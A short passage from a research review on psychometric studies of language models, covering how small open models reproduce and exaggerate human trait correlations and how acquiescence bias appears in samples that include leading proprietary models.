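Small models can still reproduce human traits when they have a person to imitate. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 open models of at most 14 billion parameters the answers of 272 people to one questionnaire, and had the models predict those people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the correlations that people's answers show between scales, but exaggerated them. So a model can predict which traits tend to go together in people without showing stable traits when it answers as itself. Because the models exaggerated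 the correlations, general factors found in simulated respondents should be interpreted with caution.

The follow-up by Plisiecki and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about stronger models. Its first sample of 41 models included GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In that sample, acceptance of opposite statements correlated with Dimension A at .44 to .64, depending on the version of the inventory. A tendency to agree with statements therefore remains a concern in a group that includes leading models, though denial of feelings could again explain part of the correlation.

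The ten proprietary models in the study by Meyer and colleagues also had positive correlations between forward and reverse averages, but these were weaker than in the open models. With ten models, even a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.19 to .86. The results show that strong models can still have a noticeable response bias, but they don't show whether bias or traits account for more of the differences among them.
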